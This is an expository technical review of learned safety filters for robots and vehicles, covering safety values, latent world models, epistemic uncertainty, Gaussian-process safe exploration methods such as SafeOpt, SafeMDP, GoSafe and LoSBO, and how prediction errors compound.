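# Epistemic uncertainty and conformal calibration in learned safety filters

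## What is a learned safety filter, and why must it know what it does not know?

A safety filter checks each action an autonomous system proposes and replaces any that it predicts will lead to harm. The idea comes from control engineering, where it is applied to cars, drones and robot arms. A learned safety filter makes its predictions with models trained on data instead of equations of motion written by an engineer. This extends the method to situations for which nobody can write the equations, such as a robot lifting an open bag of sweets that it sees only through cameras. But learning also introduces a new kind of failure, because a trained model gives an answer even for inputs unlike anything in its training data, and that answer can be badly wrong without looking wrong. Designers therefore add an estimate of the filter's epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that comes from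 gaps in what it has learned. Many use conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a stated error rate, to decide how much of this uncertainty to accept.

### The loop

At every time step, the task policy, which pursues the goal, proposes an action. A predictor estimates the state that action would lead to and scores how safe that state is. If the score is above a threshold, the system executes the action. If not, a fallback policy, whose only aim is to keep the system safe, acts instead. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) divide the filter's work into monitoring and intervention, and argue that every safety filter relies on some fallback policy, whether or not its designers call it one.

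Written out, the switching rule is

$$
a_t = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{task}}(z_t) & \text{if } V(\hat z_{t+1}) > \delta \\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(z_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here $z_t$ is the current state, $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state if the task policy's action is executed, $V$ is the safety value and $\delta$ is the threshold. Some filters search for the smallest correction that makes the proposed action safe instead of switching.

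The rule does not refer to the goal, so the same filter can work with a trained policy or a person using a joystick, and engineers can improve the task policy without changing the filter. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes applying the scheme to conversational systems, where a filter might amend an answer to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

The hard part of designing a safety filter is making it interfere only when necessary. Safety alone is easy, since a robot that never moves will not hit anything. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype driverless cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy road. To avoid such excessive caution, the filter needs a good measure of how close the system is to danger.

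### The safety value

Designers start by defining a failure set, the states that the system must never enter. A standard test case is the Dubins car, a simulated car that drives at a fixed speed and can only steer. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a version in which the car moves at 1 metre per second and its steering is set every 0.05 seconds to go straight or to turn left or right at 1.25 radians per second. The failure set is a disc with a radius of half a metre.

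A filter that checked only whether the car had entered the failure set, here the disc, would intervene too late. At that rate of turn, the tightest circle the car can drive has a radius of 0.8 metres, so a car heading for the middle of the disc must start to turn about half a metre before the edge. If it gets any closer before turning, it is still outside the disc but can no longer avoid entering it. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

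The safety value solves this by looking ahead. Let $\ell(s)$ be a margin that is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it, for instance the distance to the obstacle. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin that the system will meet from there on, if it acts as safely as it can:

$$
V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)
$$

A value below zero means that failure lies ahead even under the best available policy.

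Taking the minimum over time distinguishes this approach from ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect the largest sum of rewards. Suppose a car passes through states with margins 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The sum is 1.7, which looks like a good drive, but the minimum is −0.2 because the car crashed, and safe driving afterwards cannot raise it. Hsu and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician Rufus Isaacs's work on pursuit games, where the closest approach determines whether the pursuer catches the evader.

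Nobody has to simulate every possible future to find $V$, because the values of neighbouring states constrain each other. The worst moment on the best path is either now or later:

$$
V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}
$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. This is the safety Bellman equation. A learning algorithm would like to start from a guess and apply the equation over and over until the values settle, but the equation as it stands does not force them to settle on the right answer. Take a robot at rest with margin 1, whose next state is the same state. The equation then reads $V = \min\{1, V\}$, and every number up to 1 satisfies it.

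Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, repaired this with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$
V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}
$$

For the resting robot, only $V = 1$ now satisfies the equation. In general, each application of the discounted equation shrinks the gap between any two guesses by at least the factor $\gamma$, so repeated application converges to a single answer. *$\lambda$-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the original safety value.

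When $\gamma$ is low, the repair can make an unsafe state look safe. If the current margin is 1 and the best achievable value at the next step is −0.1, failure is certain. With $\gamma = 0.85$, the discounted value is 0.15 − 0.085 = 0.065, so the state wrongly passes as safe. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the value is about −0.1, and the state is correctly classed as unsafe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, therefore raised $\gamma$ from 0.85 to 0.9999 while training their filters for robot arms.

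Once $V$ is known, the switching rule needs to predict only one step ahead, because the value of the next state already accounts for everything after it. The same calculation gives the fallback policy, which takes the action with the highest $V$ at the next state. In theory the threshold $\delta$ could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it at 0.4 in a simulated manipulation task and 0.3 on a real robot, and note that practitioners leave such a margin for numerical errors and delays.

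### Learning the value from camera images

The Dubins car has only three state variables, two coordinates and a heading, so a computer can calculate $V$ on a grid. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and according to Hsu and colleagues, the method becomes infeasible beyond about six. A bag of sweets in a robot's gripper has far more than six, and no one can write a formula for how far it is from spilling.

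Nakamura and colleagues' latent safety filter does the whole calculation in a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. An encoder compresses each camera image into a latent state, a list of numbers (544 of them for the Dubins car), and the world model predicts how that list changes with each action. People, or the simulator in simulated tasks, label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier trained on these labels supplies the margin $\ell$. Reinforcement learning then finds $V$ and the fallback policy using only sequences that the world model generates, called its imagination, so the robot can learn what leads to spills without causing more of them. To keep these sequences realistic, the researchers started each one for the car from a real recorded image and cut it off after 25 steps.

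In the Dubins car test, the image-based fallback policy kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting states in which escape was possible, close to the 246 achieved by a policy trained with the true coordinates. In a simulation where a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them, the safety value turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected failure only at step 28, when the blocks were already on the table.

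The researchers then tested the filter on a real robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles, using a task policy trained on bad habits. Without the filter, the arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and only one sweet fell out in 3 of those. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed on two of three kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The researchers guess that the image encoder recognised these as bags, but the world model had no data on how they move. More generally, they say the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict.

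### Ignorance, randomness and error rates

A model can be uncertain for two reasons. Someone who has just moved to a city doesn't know how long the bus to work takes, partly because they have never taken it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and a few weeks of commuting will remove it. Even after years of commuting, they still won't know exactly how long the next trip will take, because traffic differs from day to day. This remaining uncertainty is called aleatoric and comes from randomness in the world.

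Seo and colleagues point out that a filter that doesn't separate epistemic uncertainty (gaps in the model's data) from aleatoric uncertainty (noise in the outcomes) may make two kinds of error. It may refuse actions merely because their outcomes are noisy, even though the model captures the noise well, and it may allow actions whose outcomes the model has no information about. To detect gaps in its data, the filter needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A common way to get one is to train several models separately and measure how much their predictions differ.

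An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that its stated error rates match the observed ones. For example, of the actions with an estimated 5% risk of harm, about 5% should end in harm. An estimate that is calibrated under the conditions where it was checked may not be calibrated under others.

The filter itself can miss a hazard by accepting an unsafe action, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a safe one. A stricter threshold reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, show that the encoder can make this trade-off unavoidable. If the encoder maps a safe and a dangerous situation to the same latent state, any filter working from that state must either accept the same action in both situations or reject it in both, and will be wrong in one.

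To measure the damage, they sort recorded transitions into cells of similar latent states and actions. If a filter gives one verdict per cell, rejecting the hazard in a cell with eight safe transitions and one hazard produces eight false alarms. They prove that the lowest false-alarm rate possible for such a filter, if it accepts no recorded hazard, is the share of safe transitions that lie in cells containing a hazard. Calibration does not reduce these false alarms. A poor classifier can meet the same limit on missed hazards as a good one, but typically by rejecting more safe actions.

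### A car that jumps out of danger

Seo and colleagues use a Dubins car and two hazards, a grey disc and a purple rectangle, to show the basic failure of an uncalibrated filter. The world model's training data contain no example of the car entering the rectangle. When they have the model predict the outcome of a sequence of actions that drives the car into the rectangle, the predicted images show the car vanishing from it and reappearing in a safe place.

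Because of that error, the switching rule approves the action, since the predicted next state $\hat z_{t+1}$ is safe and has a high value. The predicted state does not look unusual either, because the training data contain many cars in safe places. However, the training data contain no precedent for the transition from the current state to the predicted one.

The Bellman equation spreads the model's errors. It takes the maximum value over actions, so where the model wrongly predicts an escape, the equation uses the value of that escape. This inflated value then passes back to earlier states, and a fallback policy trained on these values may steer toward an escape that does not exist. This helps explain why Seo and colleagues find that such filters can miss even hazards that appear in the training data.

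In a second experiment they trained on 1,000 careful drives, which could reach the point of no return but never crossed it, and 50 random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. A latent filter with no uncertainty estimate classed 30% of the unsafe states as safe. The car could still escape from 181 difficult starting states, but the filter's fallback policy kept it safe in only 63% of them. Increasing the number of random drives from 50 to 500 raised the filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) from 84% to 97%, although it fell to 75% with 100 drives. More data largely fixed the problem, which indicates that it was epistemic.

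Missing data can make a filter too restrictive as well as too permissive. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on drives that contained no right turns, and its filter rejected states from which the car could have escaped only by turning right. A fixed safety margin is a poor remedy for either fault. A state that the model wrongly predicts to be safe can have as high a value as one that is safe, so a threshold strict enough to reject the first would also reject the second. The filter's caution has to vary with what the model has seen in training.

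### Where caution can enter

The test in the switching rule, $V(\hat z_{t+1}) > \delta$, has three parts, and researchers have made each of them more cautious.

One option is to predict pessimistically. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one that the encoder infers from the next camera image. It then draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius set by the recent errors, and judges the action by the lowest safety value inside the ball. While the world model predicts well, the ball stays small and the filter interferes little.

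Seo and colleagues change the safety value by adding a constraint against unfamiliar states. They treat any transition whose epistemic uncertainty exceeds a limit as a failure, just like a collision, so the value is negative wherever the system can no longer avoid such transitions.

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the switching threshold and leave the prediction and the learned value unchanged. The threshold rises after the learned value has been too optimistic and falls after a run of accurate estimates. They adapt it because a learned value is likely to be most wrong where training data are sparse, which makes any fixed threshold unreliable there.

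The choice affects what happens after the filter steps in. Training the fallback policy with a constraint against unfamiliar states teaches it to steer back towards familiar ones. A pessimistic prediction or a stricter threshold changes only when an existing fallback policy takes over, and Huriot and colleagues state that their method does not certify that policy as safe. They object to the constraint because it can keep a robot out of unfamiliar but harmless places.

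## How do Gaussian processes let a system explore while staying where it is probably safe?

A filter that keeps a robot away from unfamiliar states also keeps it from collecting data about them. Safe exploration algorithms therefore work outwards from a small region that an engineer already knows to be safe. They take measurements there, infer which neighbouring points are also safe, and take their next measurements among those. This requires a model, usually a Gaussian process, that gives every prediction an error bar, narrow near the data and wide far from it.

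Most of these algorithms choose settings for a whole trial, such as the gains of a controller, rather than single actions. Below, $x$ is a setting and $f(x)$ is the unknown safety score of a trial with that setting. The setting is safe if $f(x)$ is at least some threshold $h$.

### A distribution over functions

A Gaussian process is a collection of random variables, one for each point $x$, of which any finite number have a joint normal distribution. As a model of an unknown function, it describes which shapes of the function are likely before and after any measurement. Two ingredients define it: a mean function, which practitioners usually set to zero, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which gives the covariance between the function's values at two points. A common kernel is the squared exponential,

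$$
k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\rho^2}\right)
$$

The variance $s^2$ sets how far the function typically deviates from its mean. The length scale $\rho$ sets how quickly the correlation between the function's values at two points falls with the distance between them. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale and 0.01 at three.

Suppose the system has taken $t$ measurements $\mathbf{y}_t$, each with noise of variance $\lambda$. The updated, or posterior, mean and variance at any point are

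$$
\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_t + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t, \qquad
\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_t + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x)
$$

Here $\mathbf{K}_t$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured points, and $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ contains those between $x$ and each measured point. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The standard deviation $\sigma_t$ estimates epistemic uncertainty, so it shrinks near data and returns to $s$ far from it. The parameter $\lambda$ accounts for aleatoric uncertainty. The formula for $\sigma_t$ does not include the measured values $\mathbf{y}_t$, so a surprising measurement leaves the error bar as narrow as an expected one would, unless someone refits the kernel.

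To decide whether a point is safe, the algorithm uses a lower confidence bound, the mean minus a multiple $\beta$ of the standard deviation:

$$
\text{low}_t(x) = \mu_t(x) - \beta\,\sigma_t(x)
$$

It certifies the point if this bound is at least $h$. A point can fail because its predicted score is low or because the model has too little data near it.

Take a case small enough to calculate by hand. Safety requires $f(x) \ge 0$, and there is one noise-free measurement, $f(0)=1$. The prior mean is zero, the kernel is squared-exponential with variance 1 and length scale 1, and the bound lies two standard deviations below the mean. The formulas reduce to

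$$
\mu(x) = e^{-x^2/2}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{1-e^{-x^2}}
$$

At $x=0.25$ the mean is 0.97 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the bound is 0.48 and the point passes. The bound reaches zero where $e^{-x^2}=0.8$, at a distance of $\sqrt{\ln 1.25} \approx 0.47$, so one measurement is enough to certify every point within that distance.

Now suppose the engineer sets the length scale to 2 by mistake. The formulas depend on distance only through its ratio to the length scale, so the certified distance doubles to 0.94. Under the correct kernel, the mean at that distance is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.77, so the lower bound is −0.90. The chance that the point is unsafe is about 20%, compared with about 2% at the edge of the correctly certified region. The engineer cannot detect the mistake from a single measurement, because both kernels fit it perfectly.

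### SafeOpt: growing a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, and most later algorithms of this kind build on it. SafeOpt searches a finite list of settings for the one with the highest $f$, without ever trying one whose $f$ is below $h$, so $f$ measures both performance and safety. In one of the paper's applications, electrical stimulation of the injured spinal cord, $f$ is the muscle response, and unsafe settings are often painful and set back rehabilitation.

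SafeOpt starts from a seed set $S_0$ of settings that are safe for certain; without one it could not take its first measurement. In each round it updates the Gaussian process and calculates an interval $\mu_t(x) \pm \beta_t\sigma_t(x)$ for every setting. It intersects this interval with those from earlier rounds, so that the bounds can only tighten. Then it enlarges the safe set:

$$
S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \big\{ x' : \text{low}_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \big\}
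$$

where $d$ is the distance between two settings and $L$, the Lipschitz constant, is an upper limit on how steeply $f$ can change. If a setting has a lower bound of 0.9, the threshold is 0 and the slope never exceeds 2, then every setting within 0.45 of it joins the safe set. Sui and colleagues add that the algorithm can also certify $x'$ by its own lower bound, as in the calculation above, and that in practice it can do without $L$ altogether.

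SafeOpt chooses each measurement from the two kinds of setting in the safe set that are worth measuring. Potential maximisers are settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound found so far. Potential expanders would bring at least one new setting into the safe set if the measurement came out at the upper bound. SafeOpt measures the candidate with the widest interval, and stops when that interval is narrower than a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$.

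Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe and, after a finite number of rounds, the best setting it knows is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reachable one. A setting is reachable if a chain of certified steps leads to it from the seed. A better setting beyond an unsafe gap does not count, because SafeOpt could not certify it without crossing the gap. The proof assumes that $f$ respects the slope limit, that the noise is bounded, and that $\beta_t$ is large enough, which is the hardest of these conditions to meet.

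In tests on 100 random functions, SafeOpt very rarely sampled below the threshold, whereas a standard optimiser that always tries the setting with the highest upper bound did so regularly. The same pattern appeared in recorded muscle responses from rats and in film ratings. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, the standard optimiser's fourth recommendation was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold. SafeOpt's first four recommendations, beginning with *The Empire Strikes Back*, all met the threshold. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied the algorithm to a physical small drone, starting from one safe set of controller parameters.

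### SafeMDP: a safe way back

SafeOpt can try any certified setting next, but a robot exploring terrain has to travel through the places in between, and it may enter a place that is harmless in itself but has no safe exit. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended the method to this case with an algorithm named SafeMDP. SafeMDP applies when there are finitely many states and the robot knows exactly where each action leads. The robot does not know which states are safe, so it models their safety with a Gaussian process.

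The robot adds a new state to its safe set only if the confidence bounds certify the state as safe, the robot can reach it in one step from the previous safe set, and it can return from there to that set through certified states only. The robot then picks the most uncertain state that could enlarge the safe set and takes the shortest certified path to it. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores the whole safely reachable region to the chosen accuracy.

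The return path serves as a fallback policy, but requiring one is stricter than requiring a positive safety value. A plateau where the robot could drive safely forever has a positive safety value even if the robot cannot get back up the slope it came down. SafeMDP rejects such a plateau, so the robot can always return to any part of its certified region to take more measurements.

In a test of SafeMDP, a simulated rover explored a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The rover could handle slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety threshold was 25. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. A version without the return condition soon reached a state from which no safe path led to its next target. A version without the safety condition crossed the rim of the crater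 and attempted an unsafe action.

These results do not test the theorem directly. The researchers used a constant $\beta$ because the value that the proof requires makes the rover very cautious. A constant $\beta$ aims for safety in each iteration separately, not over the whole run. The researchers also had to tune the kernel to get both safety and useful exploration on a map with one-metre resolution.

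### GoSafe: reaching other islands of safety

SafeOpt may miss the best setting because it cannot leave its starting safe region. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoSafe* that this restriction comes partly from treating a trial as a single event. A trial on a robot takes time, so another policy can take over if the trial starts to go wrong. They score a trial's safety by the smallest margin reached during the trial. The safety value is also a smallest margin, but for the best possible policy instead of one fixed policy.

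GoSafe learns which pairs of policy and starting state are safe. It works in three stages:

1. With the starting state fixed, it runs SafeOpt on the policy's parameters.
2. It varies the starting state as well, which shows from which states each certified policy can keep the system safe.
3. It tries policies that it has not certified, and monitors the state throughout. If the state reaches the border of the region where some certified policy can still take over, that policy does so, and the trial ends.

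In its last stage, GoSafe is a safety filter with a fallback policy and a switching region learned from its own trials. If an uncertified policy completes a trial without intervention, it becomes the seed of a new safe region, which GoSafe explores with SafeOpt. GoSafe has the same safety guarantee as SafeOpt. It is also guaranteed to come within the chosen accuracy of the best policy overall, provided that the best policy never takes the system to the border of the learnable region.

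The researchers tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm, and let it learn two of the controller's gains. After 20 iterations of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 of the second stage, it found a separate safe region with a slightly better controller. It had to interrupt most of the global trials, but the pole never fell. An optimiser that learns the constraints without guaranteeing safety found a similar controller in far fewer iterations, 28 and 18 in two runs, but dropped the pole 10 and 7 times. Here too, the researchers set $\beta$ to a constant.

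### How wide the error bar must be

If a function really is a random draw from the Gaussian process, its value at any one point lies within two standard deviations of the mean about 95% of the time. Safe exploration needs more than this. The algorithm relies on the bounds at every point and in every round, it picks each point because of what earlier measurements showed, and $f$ is one fixed function whose error bars have to hold for it in particular. The requirement is

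$$
\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } t \ge 1\,\big] \ge 1-\delta
$$

where the probability refers only to the measurement noise. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, derive from earlier theory a multiplier that achieves this and that a computer can evaluate as the data come in:

$$
\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(\mathbf{I}+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\mathbf{K}_t\Big) + 2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}
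$$

$R$ describes the size of the noise, and the square root accounts for the noise's combined effect over all rounds. The algorithm may use past data in any way to choose each point. The proof needs only that the noise in the next measurement averages zero, whatever has happened so far. This is a strength because a system that explores always influences which data it gets.

The weak point is $B$, an upper bound on the norm of $f$. Every kernel has an associated space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, equipped with a norm. For a function built from kernel bumps, $f = \sum_i \alpha_i k(\cdot,x_i)$, the norm is $\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)}$. Roughly, it is large for functions that take large values or change quickly relative to the length scale.

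For noise-free data, *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) bounds the error by the posterior standard deviation times $\sqrt{\|f\|^2-\|\mu\|^2}$, where $\|\mu\|$ is the norm of the posterior mean. In the one-measurement example, $\|\mu\|$ is 1, so two standard deviations are enough only if the norm of $f$ is at most $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. A function needs a norm of at least $\sqrt5$ to drop from 1 to 0 within a distance of 0.47, so a function with a smaller norm cannot become unsafe inside the certified region. If the engineer knows only that the norm is at most 10, the multiplier rises to 9.9 and the certified distance shrinks from 0.47 to 0.10.

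If the kernel is wrong, the theorem may not apply at all. For example, the function $e^{-x^2/2}$ has norm 1 under the kernel with length scale 1 but infinite norm under the kernel with length scale 2, so with the second kernel no norm bound $B$ makes the guarantee apply.

### What happens when the bound is a guess

The algorithm needs a numerical value for $B$ to certify anything, but no one knows how to get one for an unknown function. Fiedler and colleagues review the mathematical descriptions of the norm and find none that would let an engineer derive an upper bound from the kind of thing engineers know about a system. Practitioners have therefore replaced the whole multiplier with a constant. Fiedler and colleagues list implementations that use 2, 3 and 4, and know of none before theirs that used a valid bound.

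They measured the consequences on artificial functions whose norm they could set. First they generated 100 functions of norm 10 with a squared-exponential kernel. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the predicted mean everywhere. On average, the function left this band in 27% of the data sets, but the rate varied greatly between functions.

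Leaving the band somewhere does not necessarily lead to an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, for 20 iterations per run. Where the algorithm calculated its multiplier from a norm, they set the permitted failure probability to 1%. The last column shows their own remedy, LoSBO, discussed below. "Performance" is the function's value at the setting the algorithm finally preferred, scaled from the safety threshold (0%) to the function's maximum (100%).

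| | Constant multiplier of 2 | Norm set to 2.5 | Norm set to 10 (correct) | Norm set to 20 | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unsafe trial, average | 3.95% | 0.859% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same, for the worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never started exploring | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.018% |
| Performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

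With the norm set to a quarter of its true value, more than 13% of runs on the worst function included an unsafe trial, even though the average failure rate across functions was below the permitted 1%. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, so a low average does not show that the method is working. An engineer tuning one system does not know whether it resembles the average function or the worst.

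With the correct norm there were no unsafe trials, but in 30% of runs the bounds were so wide that exploration never began. Doubling the norm raised that share to 68%. An engineer who doesn't know the norm therefore can't just pick a very large number, and Fiedler and colleagues add that it is hard even to say which numbers would count as large.

Setting the length scale to four times its true value also produced unsafe trials, even though the norm was correct. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often this happened. It reports 12.57% of all runs but only 943 of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function, whose rate should be at least as high as the overall rate.

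These failure rates come from simulated functions of one variable and do not carry over to any particular robot. SafeOpt with a constant multiplier has worked in many laboratories. Fiedler and colleagues conclude from this record and their own results that such implementations behave cautiously but do not enforce a hard safety constraint. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), makes the stronger claim that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm.

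### Remedies since 2024

Fiedler and colleagues' own remedy is to take the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), certifies a new setting $x$ from the latest measurement $y$ at $x_{\text{last}}$ if

$$
y - E - L\,d(x_{\text{last}},x) \ge h
$$

where $E$ is the largest possible noise and $L$ again limits the slope. The Gaussian process only picks which certified setting to try next. A wrong kernel can then waste trials but cannot make them unsafe, and if $E$ and $L$ are correct, safety is certain and not merely probable. Engineers can also relate a limit on the slope to what they know of a machine, which they cannot do with the norm.

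LoSBO performed best in the table, but it had an advantage because the researchers set $L$ to 10% above the value they calculated from the true function, which practitioners would not know. They point out that estimating $L$ from data does not solve the problem, because the measurements used for the estimate would also have to be safe. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores everything it safely could.

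Other researchers keep the norm and estimate it. *PACSBO* (2024) adapted SafeOpt to need no prior knowledge of the norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) added a proof that the resulting search is safe. Its algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, calculates their norms, and uses one of the largest as $B$. As measurements accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate tightens. In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the algorithm underestimated the norm twice.

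The proof assumes that the norm of the true function and those of the random functions come from the same probability distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that no one has access to the distribution the true function came from, so the assumption amounts to a prior belief about that function. The engineer no longer guesses a number but still has to guess how to generate the random functions. The guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's. With the settings in Tokmak and colleagues' experiments, the bounds hold with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and that statement has a confidence of 99%.

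Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm without random functions. The smoothest curve through a set of noise-free measurements never has a larger norm than the true function, and its norm rises as the measurements become denser. In the one-measurement example, the curve's norm is 1, so the true norm could be 1 or anything larger. For certain kernels, they prove how fast the gap between the two norms closes if the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. Their algorithm fits a second curve to the rising norms and uses the value at which it levels off as the estimate.

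This requires the system to sample the whole domain safely and without noise, which is realistic for an engineer approximating an existing controller on a computer, but not for a robot in unknown terrain. The theory also doesn't cover the squared-exponential kernel. Wenzel and colleagues themselves write that learning-based control has no general solution to the problem yet. New methods still assume a bound on the norm, including *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025), which models a system's unknown dynamics with Gaussian processes, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), which relaxes the usual assumptions about noise.

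### Many dimensions and large datasets

In each round, SafeOpt checks every candidate setting to find the safe set, the maximisers and the expanders, so continuous settings have to be reduced to a finite grid. Sui and colleagues used 50 points along each of two axes, or 2,500 in total. The same spacing in six dimensions gives more than 15 billion points. A coarser grid has fewer points, but the safe set cannot grow once neighbouring points are further apart than the distance over which a measurement can certify safety. Fiedler and colleagues put the practical limit at about three dimensions.

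Several methods avoid searching one large grid. *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) rewrites SafeOpt's choice of the next point as a series of optimisation problems. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* selects the most informative safe point directly from the posterior. In LoSBO, the safe set is a union of balls around past measurements. Fiedler and colleagues search inside each ball with standard optimisers and tested this in up to ten dimensions.

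Tokmak and colleagues divide the space into small boxes around past measurements and give each box its own grid and its own norm. The local norm is often smaller than the global one, because functions tend to change most abruptly in unsafe regions. They used this method to correct policies for six simulated machines after altering the simulations, such as by adding wind to a lunar lander. It improved all six policies without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt with a low guess for the norm crashed the lander, and it hardly explored in the two largest problems, which had six and eight dimensions.

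A better search does not reduce the number of measurements needed to cover the space. If each measurement certifies only a ball of radius 0.47 length scales, as in the example, and the domain is ten length scales wide, covering it takes 11 measurements on a line and more than 17 million in six dimensions. Neighbouring measurements together certify more than they would separately, so the real number is lower, but it still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions unless the function depends on only a few of its inputs.

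The Gaussian process cannot handle so many measurements anyway. Computing the posterior and the multiplier $\beta_t$ requires the matrix $\mathbf{K}_t$, which has a row and a column for every measurement. With standard methods, memory grows with the square of the number of measurements and computing time with the cube. This hardly matters for a controller tuned in 30 trials, but for 100,000 recorded transitions the matrix has ten billion entries. No one has shown these guarantees to be usable with inputs anywhere near as large as the 544-number latent states of Nakamura and colleagues' filter.

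## How do Bayesian models and ensembles carry uncertainty into a prediction several steps ahead?

SafeOpt and its successors certify a whole trial at once, so they don't have to predict the system's path during the trial. A safety filter has to evaluate individual actions, and an action can lead to harm many steps later. Nakamura and colleagues' filter accounts for these later steps with a safety value learned in advance. A predictive safety filter instead calculates where the next few actions could take the system while it is running. It allows an action only if it can find a safe plan that starts with that action. To do this, it needs a world model whose uncertainty it can carry from one step to the next.

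### How errors compound

A Bayesian world model is a probability distribution over dynamics functions, which give the next state from the current state and action. Each recorded transition makes the functions that fit it badly less probable, and the resulting distribution is the posterior. With Gaussian processes, engineers usually fit one process to each state variable. The formulas for the posterior mean and standard deviation are the same as before, except that the input $x$ is now a state-action pair instead of a controller setting.

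To predict two steps ahead, the model takes its first prediction as the input for the second, so any error in the first carries over. Suppose that the system multiplies a deviation by a factor $F$ at each step and that a single prediction is off by at most $e$. The largest possible error $r_n$ after $n$ steps then follows

$$
r_{n+1} = F\,r_n + e, \qquad r_0 = 0
$$

With $F = 1.2$ and $e = 0.05$, the error can reach 0.37 after five steps and 1.30 after ten, 26 times the one-step error. If a feedback controller corrects deviations along the way and lowers $F$ to 0.8, the error never exceeds 0.25.

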